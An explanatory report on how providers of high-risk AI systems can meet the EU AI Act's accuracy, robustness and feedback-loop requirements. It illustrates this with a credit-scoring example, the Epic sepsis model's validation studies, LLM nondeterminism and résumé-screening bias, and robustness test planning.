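# Technical means of meeting accuracy, robustness and feedback-loop requirements for high-risk AI systems

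## What does EU law require of high-risk AI systems on accuracy, robustness and feedback loops?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its rules start later. The Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and the European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. Most systems are subject to light requirements or none. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assist in surgery, fall in between and are subject to most of the Act's technical requirements.

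Article 15 sets out the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to do its job well enough and keep doing it when something goes wrong. If it continues to learn in use, its developer must also stop the system's biased outputs from shaping what it learns next. Legislators put no numbers in the article, leaving them to technical standards, guidelines and, where neither exists, the developer's judgment.

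Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. If it approved them all, 500 applicants would default (fail to repay) and 9,500 would repay. The bank uses an AI system to estimate each applicant's risk and refuses those who score worst. It can go wrong by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. It only finds out about the first kind of mistake, because it has no repayment record for people it refused.

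### Which systems and companies the Act covers

A system can become high-risk in two ways, the first of which is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I (medical devices and toys, for example), and if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law instead. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission must specify by August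 2027 where equivalent sector rules can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15.

The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. Article 6, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Credit scorers may not be able to rely on this exception, because another law firm, William Fry, reports that the Commission's May 2026 draft classification guidelines treat credit-scoring systems as high-risk whatever else they do.

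Article 15 binds the provider. Article 3 defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys one is normally only the deployer, but it becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

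The 2026 amendment also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for Annex I systems now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, and they did not change the wording of Article 15. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a private bank starts using its system in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, the system may therefore never have to meet Article 15. Neither the amended provision nor its recital mentions retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a significant design change.

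### How a provider shows compliance

Article 15 belongs to a type of EU product law in which legislators set goals, called essential requirements, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe the process for AI in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

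Following a standard is voluntary. A provider can meet Article 15 in another way, but must then make its own case that its method is good enough. Providers have little choice but to do this for now, because only a standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that month.

In a conformity assessment, the system is checked against the requirements. For Annex I products, this is part of the product's existing assessment procedure. For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks the system itself, declares conformity "on its sole responsibility" under Annex VI, and keeps the documentation for ten years. So nobody outside the bank has to examine its scoring system before the bank starts using it. The presumption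 of conformity would help the bank mostly later, if a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) asked how it had decided that the system was accurate enough.

### What Article 15 requires, clause by clause

Under the general duty in Article 15(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. (Recitals give the reasons for a law and help in interpreting it, but are not binding by themselves.) The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so providers have some influence over the standard they must meet. For example, a system intended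 for small consumer loans must be accurate enough for those loans, but its provider need not show that it would work for mortgages.

The Act does not define accuracy. In machine learning, it usually means the share of outputs that are correct. Nolte and colleagues read it more broadly, as good performance by whatever metric suits the system, because paragraph 3 refers to "relevant accuracy metrics", which implies that there are several. They also point to Annex IV, on technical documentation, under which providers measure accuracy overall and separately for the groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. For the bank, one figure covering all 10,000 applicants would not be enough.

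Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and puts no duty on providers. Paragraph 3 contains the most concrete duty in the article, which is that providers must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Under Recital 74, this information should be easy for deployers to understand and free of misleading statements. A bank that buys a scoring system can then compare the vendor's declared figures with the outcomes of its own loans.

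For robustness, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. For example, an applicant may enter a yearly income in a box meant for a monthly one, the connection to a credit bureau may fail, or two databases may disagree about whether an applicant has a job. Providers must take both technical measures, such as a plausibility check on the income box, and organisational ones, such as a rota of staff who take over when the credit bureau's data stops arriving. Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the list of disturbances and gives an example of a technical solution, a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves boundaries that the provider has set in advance.

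Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Engineers usually distinguish between the two. A backup keeps the service going after a component fails, for example by switching the bank to a second credit bureau. A fail-safe plan stops or limits the service in a controlled way, for example by suspending the bank's automatic decisions until the first bureau is back. Because the clause is optional, a provider can use either, both or something else, as long as the system is resilient enough.

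The last part of paragraph 4 deals with feedback loops in systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market or enter service. Providers must develop such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

### Where the wording is unclear

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, which sounds far stricter. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. However, they add that providers take account of the intended purpose and the state of the art under Article 8, and that under Article 9 providers balance the requirements against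 each other and may leave a residual risk if it is acceptable.

This is probably the only workable reading, since a literal one has no stopping point. The bank could always add a third credit bureau, then a fourth. Even under this reading, the provider has to decide when another safeguard is no longer worth its drawbacks, which may include lower accuracy. Nolte and colleagues cite some studies that found that training a model to be more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, and others that found the two goals compatible.

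Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most research on robustness studies models. A model is one part of a system, alongside databases, sensors, user interfaces, network connections and code that prepares inputs and processes outputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component separately and then work out the performance of the whole system from the parts. The first step is sound advice, because a scoring model can pass every laboratory test and still reject good applicants when a payroll feed starts sending income in cents.

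The second half is harder, because components affect each other. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that links several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them on the ward and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The ward system, though unchanged, may now miss patients it used to catch, because the risk scores it receives no longer mean what they did when its vendor validated it. Assessing the two systems separately would not reveal this.

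Researchers commonly measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on disturbed data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust on some accuracy metrics than on others. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a normal month the bank's system catches 300 of the 500 future defaulters and wrongly refuses 200 of the 9,500 good applicants, so 96% of its decisions are correct. If employment histories then go missing, and the system catches only 150 defaulters and wrongly refuses 100 good applicants, 95.5% of its decisions are correct. The system looks very robust if the provider reports the share of correct decisions, which has fallen by only half a percentage point, but the share of defaulters caught has fallen from 60% to 30%. Article 15 does not specify which of these two metrics the provider should report.

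"Consistently" and "lifecycle" have no definition either. The Act elsewhere uses the word "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same thing. As for consistency, Nolte and colleagues suggest that a low variance over time, in accuracy or in robustness, could count as consistent performance, and they ask the standards bodies and the Commission to say how low. Some variation is unavoidable. If the bank's system has a true detection rate of 60% and each month brings 500 would-be defaulters, chance alone will move the measured rate between about 56% and 64% in 19 months out of 20. (This assumes that the bank could learn the outcome for all 500, which it cannot.)

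Variance also has a weakness as a legal test because it ignores the order of the results. A detection rate that falls from 65% to 55% over six months, two points at a time, has the same variance as the same six figures in random order, but only the steady fall suggests that the system is getting worse. A usable definition of consistency would need to include the trend, and probably a minimum level too, since a system that is equally bad every month has no variance.

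Finally, the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity according to intent. Paragraph 4 covers unintended disturbances, such as an applicant mistyping an income. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, such as probing it for inputs that produce a false approval. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so Nolte and colleagues propose a rough mapping that places non-adversarial robustness (to noise or changed data, for instance) under paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness under paragraph 5.

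EU law does not always separate robustness from cybersecurity clearly. Recital 27 still lists resistance to deliberate interference under technical robustness, which Nolte and colleagues think is left over from ethics guidelines of 2019. The EU's Cybersecurity Act covers accidents as well as attacks, but a certificate under it can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The 2026 amendment added a similar route for systems that meet the conditions of another law, on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. Both routes cover only cybersecurity, so a provider that uses them still has to show that its system is robust.

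The distinction matters because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, and the Act mentions organisational measures only for accidents. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the legislators expected more of providers where the cause is mostly within their control. That explanation fits a software bug but fits a recession poorly. A recession changes who applies for loans and who repays them, and a bank has no more control over it than over attackers.

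### Feedback loops, fixed models and retraining

Under recital 67, a feedback loop arises when a system's outputs influence its inputs in later operations. The specific duty in Article 15(4) covers only systems that continue to learn. Nolte and colleagues take this to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrives. If the bank's system worked this way, it would learn only from the loans it had approved.

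A fixed model can be part of a feedback loop too. Suppose the bank never updates its model. A refused applicant takes a more expensive loan elsewhere, falls behind on it, and comes back a year later with a worse credit record. The model's earlier output has helped produce the data it now receives. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to address such loops under Article 15(1), because a loop can reduce the accuracy that the system must maintain throughout its lifecycle.

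Other parts of the Act support these requirements. Article 10, on data, requires providers to examine their data sets for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This duty applies whether or not the system continues to learn. The 2026 amendment repeats the idea in a new Article 4a, which allows deployers, among others, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

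It is unclear whether the feedback-loop clause covers periodic retraining. Suppose the bank trains a new model every quarter on its latest loans, tests it, and has a manager approve the switch. Between switches the model is fixed. Recital 128 describes learning after market entry as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and the manager's approval is not automatic. On that reading, the clause does not apply to the bank. The clause's purpose supports the opposite reading, because biased decisions enter the training data whether the model updates every night or every quarter, and a manager who looks only at test results may not notice them. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a practitioners' guide, illustrates a feedback loop with a biased hiring system that becomes more biased against one group when its developer retrains it on its own outputs. The guide has no legal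 authority, but it describes the mechanism the clause is meant to control.

Article 43 also uses the words "continue to learn". It requires a provider that substantially modifies a system to repeat the conformity assessment, but exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined and documented those changes in advance. A bank that relies on this exemption for its quarterly retraining could hardly claim that the feedback-loop clause does not apply to it. The bank might not need the exemption, though, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3 already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. Schnurr lists routine retraining on the last twelve months of data among the ambiguous cases, and as of June 2026 the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on the subject.

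Until they arrive, the bank would be wise to treat quarterly retraining as continued learning. Articles 10 and 15(1) probably require it to control the loop even if retraining does not count as continued learning. The main difference is that the feedback-loop clause requires the bank to reduce the risk as far as possible, while Article 15(1) requires only an appropriate level of accuracy.

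## How should accuracy be measured and declared?

Article 15 lets the provider choose the metric, and the choice can decide whether a system looks good or useless. Suppose the bank's system flags 80% of the applicants who would default and clears 90% of those who would repay. Of the 500 future defaulters among its 10,000 applicants, it catches 400 and misses 100. Of the 9,500 good applicants, it clears 8,550 and wrongly flags 950. (As before, this assumes known outcomes for refused applicants.) These four counts make up a confusion matrix:

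| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 true positives (TP) | 950 false positives (FP) |
| Cleared | 100 false negatives (FN) | 8,550 true negatives (TN) |

Most common metrics are ratios of these counts. The last column below gives their values if the bank scrapped the system and approved everyone.

| Metric | Formula | With the system | Approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
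| Sensitivity (or recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 29.6% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 43% | 0% |
| Accuracy (share correct) | (TP + TN) / all cases | 89.5% | 95% |

The system makes a smaller share of correct decisions than the bank would by approving everyone. That policy would be right 95% of the time, because 95% of applicants would repay, but it would catch no defaulters. The system also has low precision, since about seven in ten of the applicants it flags would have repaid. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number and gives them equal weight, which may not suit the bank.

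Precision also depends on how common defaults are. At a lender where 10% of applicants would default, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 800 defaulters and wrongly flag 900 good applicants, so its precision would be 47%. A bank therefore cannot assume that a vendor's declared precision will hold for its own applicants.

### Thresholds, costs and calibration

Most scoring systems estimate a risk, and the bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above some threshold. With a higher threshold, the same model might catch only 300 defaulters but wrongly flag only 200 good applicants. The better threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a default costs the bank €5,000 and refusing a good applicant costs it €500 in lost profit. The lower threshold then costs €975,000 a month in mistakes and the higher one €1.1 million. If refusing a good applicant costs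 €1,000 instead, the higher threshold is cheaper, at €1.2 million against €1.45 million.

In general, the bank should refuse an applicant when the expected loss from lending exceeds the expected loss from refusing. If p is the applicant's probability of default, that happens when p is greater than C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_default), where C_refusal is the cost of refusing an applicant who would have repaid and C_default is the cost of a default. If these costs are €500 and €5,000, the threshold is 9.1%.

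The bank's own costs leave out the harm to people it wrongly refuses. In its guide to accuracy, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises providers to consider both the system's purpose and its risks to people's rights when choosing metrics. If the bank added €500 for the harm to each wrongly refused applicant, its threshold would rise to 16.7%.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every defaulter scores above every repayer.

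The AUC does not change with the default rate, so a model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms. In its guide, AESIA prefers a precision-recall curve for data in which one outcome is rare, but the guide's worked example, a system that detects false reports, uses the AUC.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, among applicants with an estimated risk of p, a share p actually default. Developers can check this by grouping applicants with similar estimates. Out of 1,000 applicants with estimates near 5%, about 50 should default. If a faulty model doubled every estimate, the applicants would stay in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change. But a bank using the 9.1% threshold would start refusing people whose true risk was just under 5%.

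### How to build a sound estimate

Developers estimate all these metrics on a test set, a sample of cases with known outcomes that they kept out of training. The test set should resemble the cases the system will handle in its intended use. In its false-report example, AESIA has the provider collect reports "in equal proportion for each territory". If that means equal numbers from each region, the provider can estimate accuracy well within each region, but must weight the regional figures by each region's real share of reports to estimate accuracy nationwide.

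Leakage occurs when a system benefits during testing from information it would not have in real use. The simplest form is a case that appears in both the training and test data. AESIA's example prevents this by computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each report's text. A hash only catches exact copies, so if someone applies to the bank twice with slightly different details, one application may still end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

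Tuning can also cause leakage. AESIA warns that developers who use test data to adjust a model's settings will usually overestimate its accuracy. It suggests nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the result on data not used to choose them. Separating the data does not help if an input itself gives away the answer. A field that records whether a loan went to debt collection would predict default very well in old records, but it is always empty when someone applies.

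Even a low error rate in the recorded outcomes can distort test results substantially. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list 1% of good payers as defaulters, perhaps because of disputed payments. That adds 95 false defaulters to the 500 real ones. The system correctly clears about 85 of them, but the test counts each of those as a miss. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 69% although the system has not changed.

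Even with perfect records, a test set is a sample, so the provider should give a confidence interval. For a proportion p measured on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For sensitivity, n is the number of defaulters, not applicants. With 500 defaulters, a measured sensitivity of 80% has an interval of about 76% to 84%.

Intervals for small groups are much wider. Suppose 800 of the applicants are under 25 and 40 of them would default. If the system catches 28 of the 40, its sensitivity is 70%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 84%. The bank cannot tell whether the system works less well for young people or the result is due to chance. To estimate a true sensitivity of 80% to within five points either way, it would need about 250 young defaulters, or six months of applications.

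Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a system works equally well for ten groups and the bank tests each at the usual 5% significance level, the bank has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. AESIA's guide lists the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, but the stricter threshold makes real differences in small groups even harder to find.

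The guide also lists McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same cases. The test counts only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new model is right on 60 of these and the old model on 40, the bank should hesitate to call the new one better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

### What the provider must declare

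The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* describes the accuracy declaration that Article 15(3) requires in the instructions for use. The declaration must give the level at which the provider tested the system, the level "which can be expected", and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected level. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment. For the bank, those changes could include quarterly retraining.

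The technical documentation, which is for authorities rather than deployers, must contain more. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the test procedures and data, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. It also requires accuracy by group, without the qualifier "when appropriate". A bank that buys a scoring system may therefore have to ask the vendor for group results that already exist.

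AESIA's non-binding guide recommends confidence intervals and comparison with a simple baseline, though neither provision mentions them. Its baselines include a model that always predicts the most common outcome, which for the bank means approving everyone. The guide also recommends a model card, a short document that gives the metrics, the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the provider's methods for calculating the values and their uncertainty. Deployers should have an interface that shows them the system's accuracy in use, and the system should alert a person when it cannot guarantee the minimum level.

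A vendor following this advice might declare that its system caught 80% of defaulters (interval 76% to 84%) and wrongly flagged 10% of repayers, using a 9% risk threshold on 10,000 applications for small consumer loans from a stated period. It would also report the default rate in the test data, the results by group, and the types of loan it had not tested.

The guide is less helpful for choosing between metrics, because its annex lists dozens and leaves most of the choice to the provider. Its English version also calls the precision-recall curve an "accuracy-recall curve", so providers would be wise to declare each metric's formula as well as its name.

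### The Epic sepsis model

The accuracy a provider measures may differ greatly from the accuracy a deployer can expect. One example is a model that Epic, a US supplier of health-record software, sold to hundreds of hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored the patients every 15 minutes.

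Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (interval 0.62 to 0.64), substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33% and its precision was 12%. About 80% of its classifications were correct, whereas a system that never raised an alert would have been correct 93% of the time.

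Part of the gap came from different definitions of the outcome. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes one of the researchers as accepting that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both figures could be correct, but a hospital that saw only Epic's would not have known how the model would perform on the definition its doctors cared about.

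The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. They suggest that the first version performed worse partly because it used antibiotics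 as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so this predictor resembles the debt-collection field.

Results still varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At these thresholds, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. The site with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%, while a site with an AUC of 0.85 reached 26%, mainly because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

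Results also depended on what the researchers counted as one case. In Michigan, 13% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis at some point during their visit. But when the researchers counted every 15-minute score separately and looked only four hours ahead, precision was 2%.

Even the improved results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The analysis left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site, because they met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The definition also relied on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which the model's alerts could have prompted. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

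### Systems built on large language models

One further difficulty with large language models (LLMs), which generate text, is that they may answer the same question differently each time. An LLM builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words), and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so identical questions should produce identical answers.

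Language models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran one request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. Changes in batch size slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the lab used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

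Differences in wording between runs do not always affect accuracy. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the same code in each experiment, and every version was correct. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and hardware could change accuracy as well as wording, especially in models that reason at length before answering. A provider should therefore check whether the decision changes between runs, not just the wording.

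Repeated runs are useful, but they do not replace more test cases. Suppose a résumé screener judges 80% of 200 test résumés correctly, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 points either way. Running each résumé 20 times produces 4,000 results, and treating them as independent would shrink the interval to 1.2 points. But if the screener makes the same mistakes every time, the extra runs add no information and the interval should still be 5.5 points.

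Averages can also hide arbitrary treatment. If one applicant in ten gets a different decision when the system is run again, overall accuracy may barely change, but those applicants' results depend on chance. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reports the worst of three runs alongside the average. For hiring or credit, the share of applicants whose decision changes between runs would be more informative.

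The provider should run these tests at the temperature the system will use in practice. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at an ordinary temperature may get it right every time at temperature 0, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time may always get it wrong.

Results also depend on whether the system prompts the model for a score or a yes-or-no decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four LLMs on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs, running each résumé 20 times at temperature 0. They started with résumés that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones. Scores from 0 to 100 tracked these changes better than yes-or-no decisions did. For one software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but when prompted for a decision, the model still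 shortlisted the weaker résumé every time.

When asked to compare two résumés, all four models favoured whichever came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second than when it came first. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids this by having the model score each résumé separately. It then measures how often the stronger candidate scores higher, and whether the result changes when only the presentation changes.

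Scores are not interchangeable between models. In a study by Roy and colleagues, the score that best separated a model's shortlisted résumés from its rejected ones ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model. They call this poor calibration, but they compared each model's scores with its own shortlisting decisions, not with how well people did the job. The study's 15 experts agreed with the intended ranking of the résumés only 81% of the time on average. The study is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of how accurately LLMs choose employees.

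Open-ended answers, such as a summary of an applicant's experience, are even harder to test because many different answers may be acceptable. Developers often use another LLM as a grader, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 66% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), and one that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time. The grader therefore reduces the measured difference between them from 30 percentage points to 18.

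*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people grade a sample of the same answers to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The developer can then calculate true accuracy as (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the first example, this is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which gives the correct 60%. The correction widens the confidence interval because the human-graded sample adds uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a grader may make different mistakes with different systems, so developers should not apply one system's correction to another without checking.

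Human checks are still needed when several LLMs act as graders. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs gave differing final judgments on 39% of résumés. The paper treats this as a reflection of how real recruiters disagree, but the models could differ for unrelated reasons. They could also share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

Many providers will build on an LLM that another company controls. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements for recruitment systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions, developed with a bank. One question is how the provider tells recruiters that two candidates' scores are too close to separate. The checklist leaves accuracy thresholds to the provider and has not yet been tested with users.

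Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act entitles such providers to much less information about the underlying model than it gives authorities. A provider can still measure accuracy by running its own test cases, but it may be unable to find out whether the model's training data included similar cases. Using recent, unpublished cases reduces the risk that it did. The provider also needs to state which model version and prompt its accuracy figures apply to, and repeat the tests when either changes.

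## How can developers test whether a system withstands errors and changed conditions?

Engineers describe a breakdown as a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the incorrect internal state it causes, and a failure is the incorrect service that results. Suppose the bank's connection to the credit bureau times out, which is a fault. The software fills the gap with a zero, so the system records that the applicant has never missed a payment, which is an error. If the bank then lends to someone it should have refused, that is a failure.

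Many faults don't lead to a wrong decision. The zero may happen to be correct, or the applicant's other debts may be so high that the system refuses her anyway. A developer who only counts wrong decisions could miss a fault that will do harm later. Tests should also check the values inside the system, for example by comparing the stored payment record with what the bureau sent.

### What must stay stable, and against what?

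Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is always relative, so developers have to specify which aspect of a system's performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it must withstand ("robustness to what").

The first choice is mostly about which metric to use, and it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, while a shop that wants to catch most thieves may care more about recall. In the earlier example, the bank's share of correct decisions hardly fell when employment histories went missing, so the bank should probably protect the share of defaulters it catches instead.

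Tamponi and colleagues suggest making the second choice by looking at the use case, the data and the type of model. Images can be blurred, noisy or affected by bad weather, while text can contain typing errors and unusual wording. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, which Article 15 treats as a cybersecurity matter. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. The comparison shows how differently researchers interpret robustness, but it doesn't show that either system needed only one kind of test. The kidney classifier, for example, could also face changed conditions if a hospital using it replaced its slide scanner.

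The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), divides the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance over many cases, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods include field trials and benchmarks. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft. It separates unusual conditions within a system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a bad microphone is within the domain and an Austrian speaker is outside it. The provider can test on Austrian speakers to show users what to expect, without committing to support them.

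The developer also has to decide what a good response to a disturbance would be. The series describes four properties:

- Stability means that the output stays the same, for example when an address contains a typing error.
- Sensitivity (unrelated to the metric of that name) means that the output may change, but only within a limit.
- Relevance concerns whether the right inputs are driving the output.
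- Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, and concerns whether a series of actions can lead to a particular state, such as a robot arm entering an area where people work.

### Turning risks into a test plan

In its guide to robustness, a companion to the one on accuracy, AESIA recommends six steps. The provider sets requirements and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. For the bank, part of the plan might look like this, with invented figures:

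| Risk | Test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants enter yearly income as monthly income | Multiply income by 12 in 1,000 test applications | The system queries at least 95% of them |
| Employment histories go missing | Delete them from test applications | The share of defaulters caught falls by at most 5 points |
| The credit bureau stops responding | Block the connection in a test copy of the system | No automatic approvals without bureau data |
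| A recession changes who defaults | Test on loans from the last recession | The system catches at least 70% of defaulters |

The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to set such thresholds before the assessment and to justify them. Otherwise they could choose thresholds that the system already meets. A provider can justify a threshold by estimating the losses it would allow. With 500 would-be defaulters a month and a loss of €5,000 on each default, a fall of 5 points means 25 more defaults and €125,000 in extra losses each month. If the bank could not accept that for the length of a typical outage, it should set a lower tolerance.

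The draft then compares the measured drop in performance with the threshold, so chance can strongly affect the result when the test set is small. Suppose the test set contains 500 defaulters and, without employment histories, the system misses 30 it used to catch and catches 5 it used to miss. The share it catches falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 7.3 points. The system passes, although its true drop could well be 7 points. A stricter plan would require the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold.

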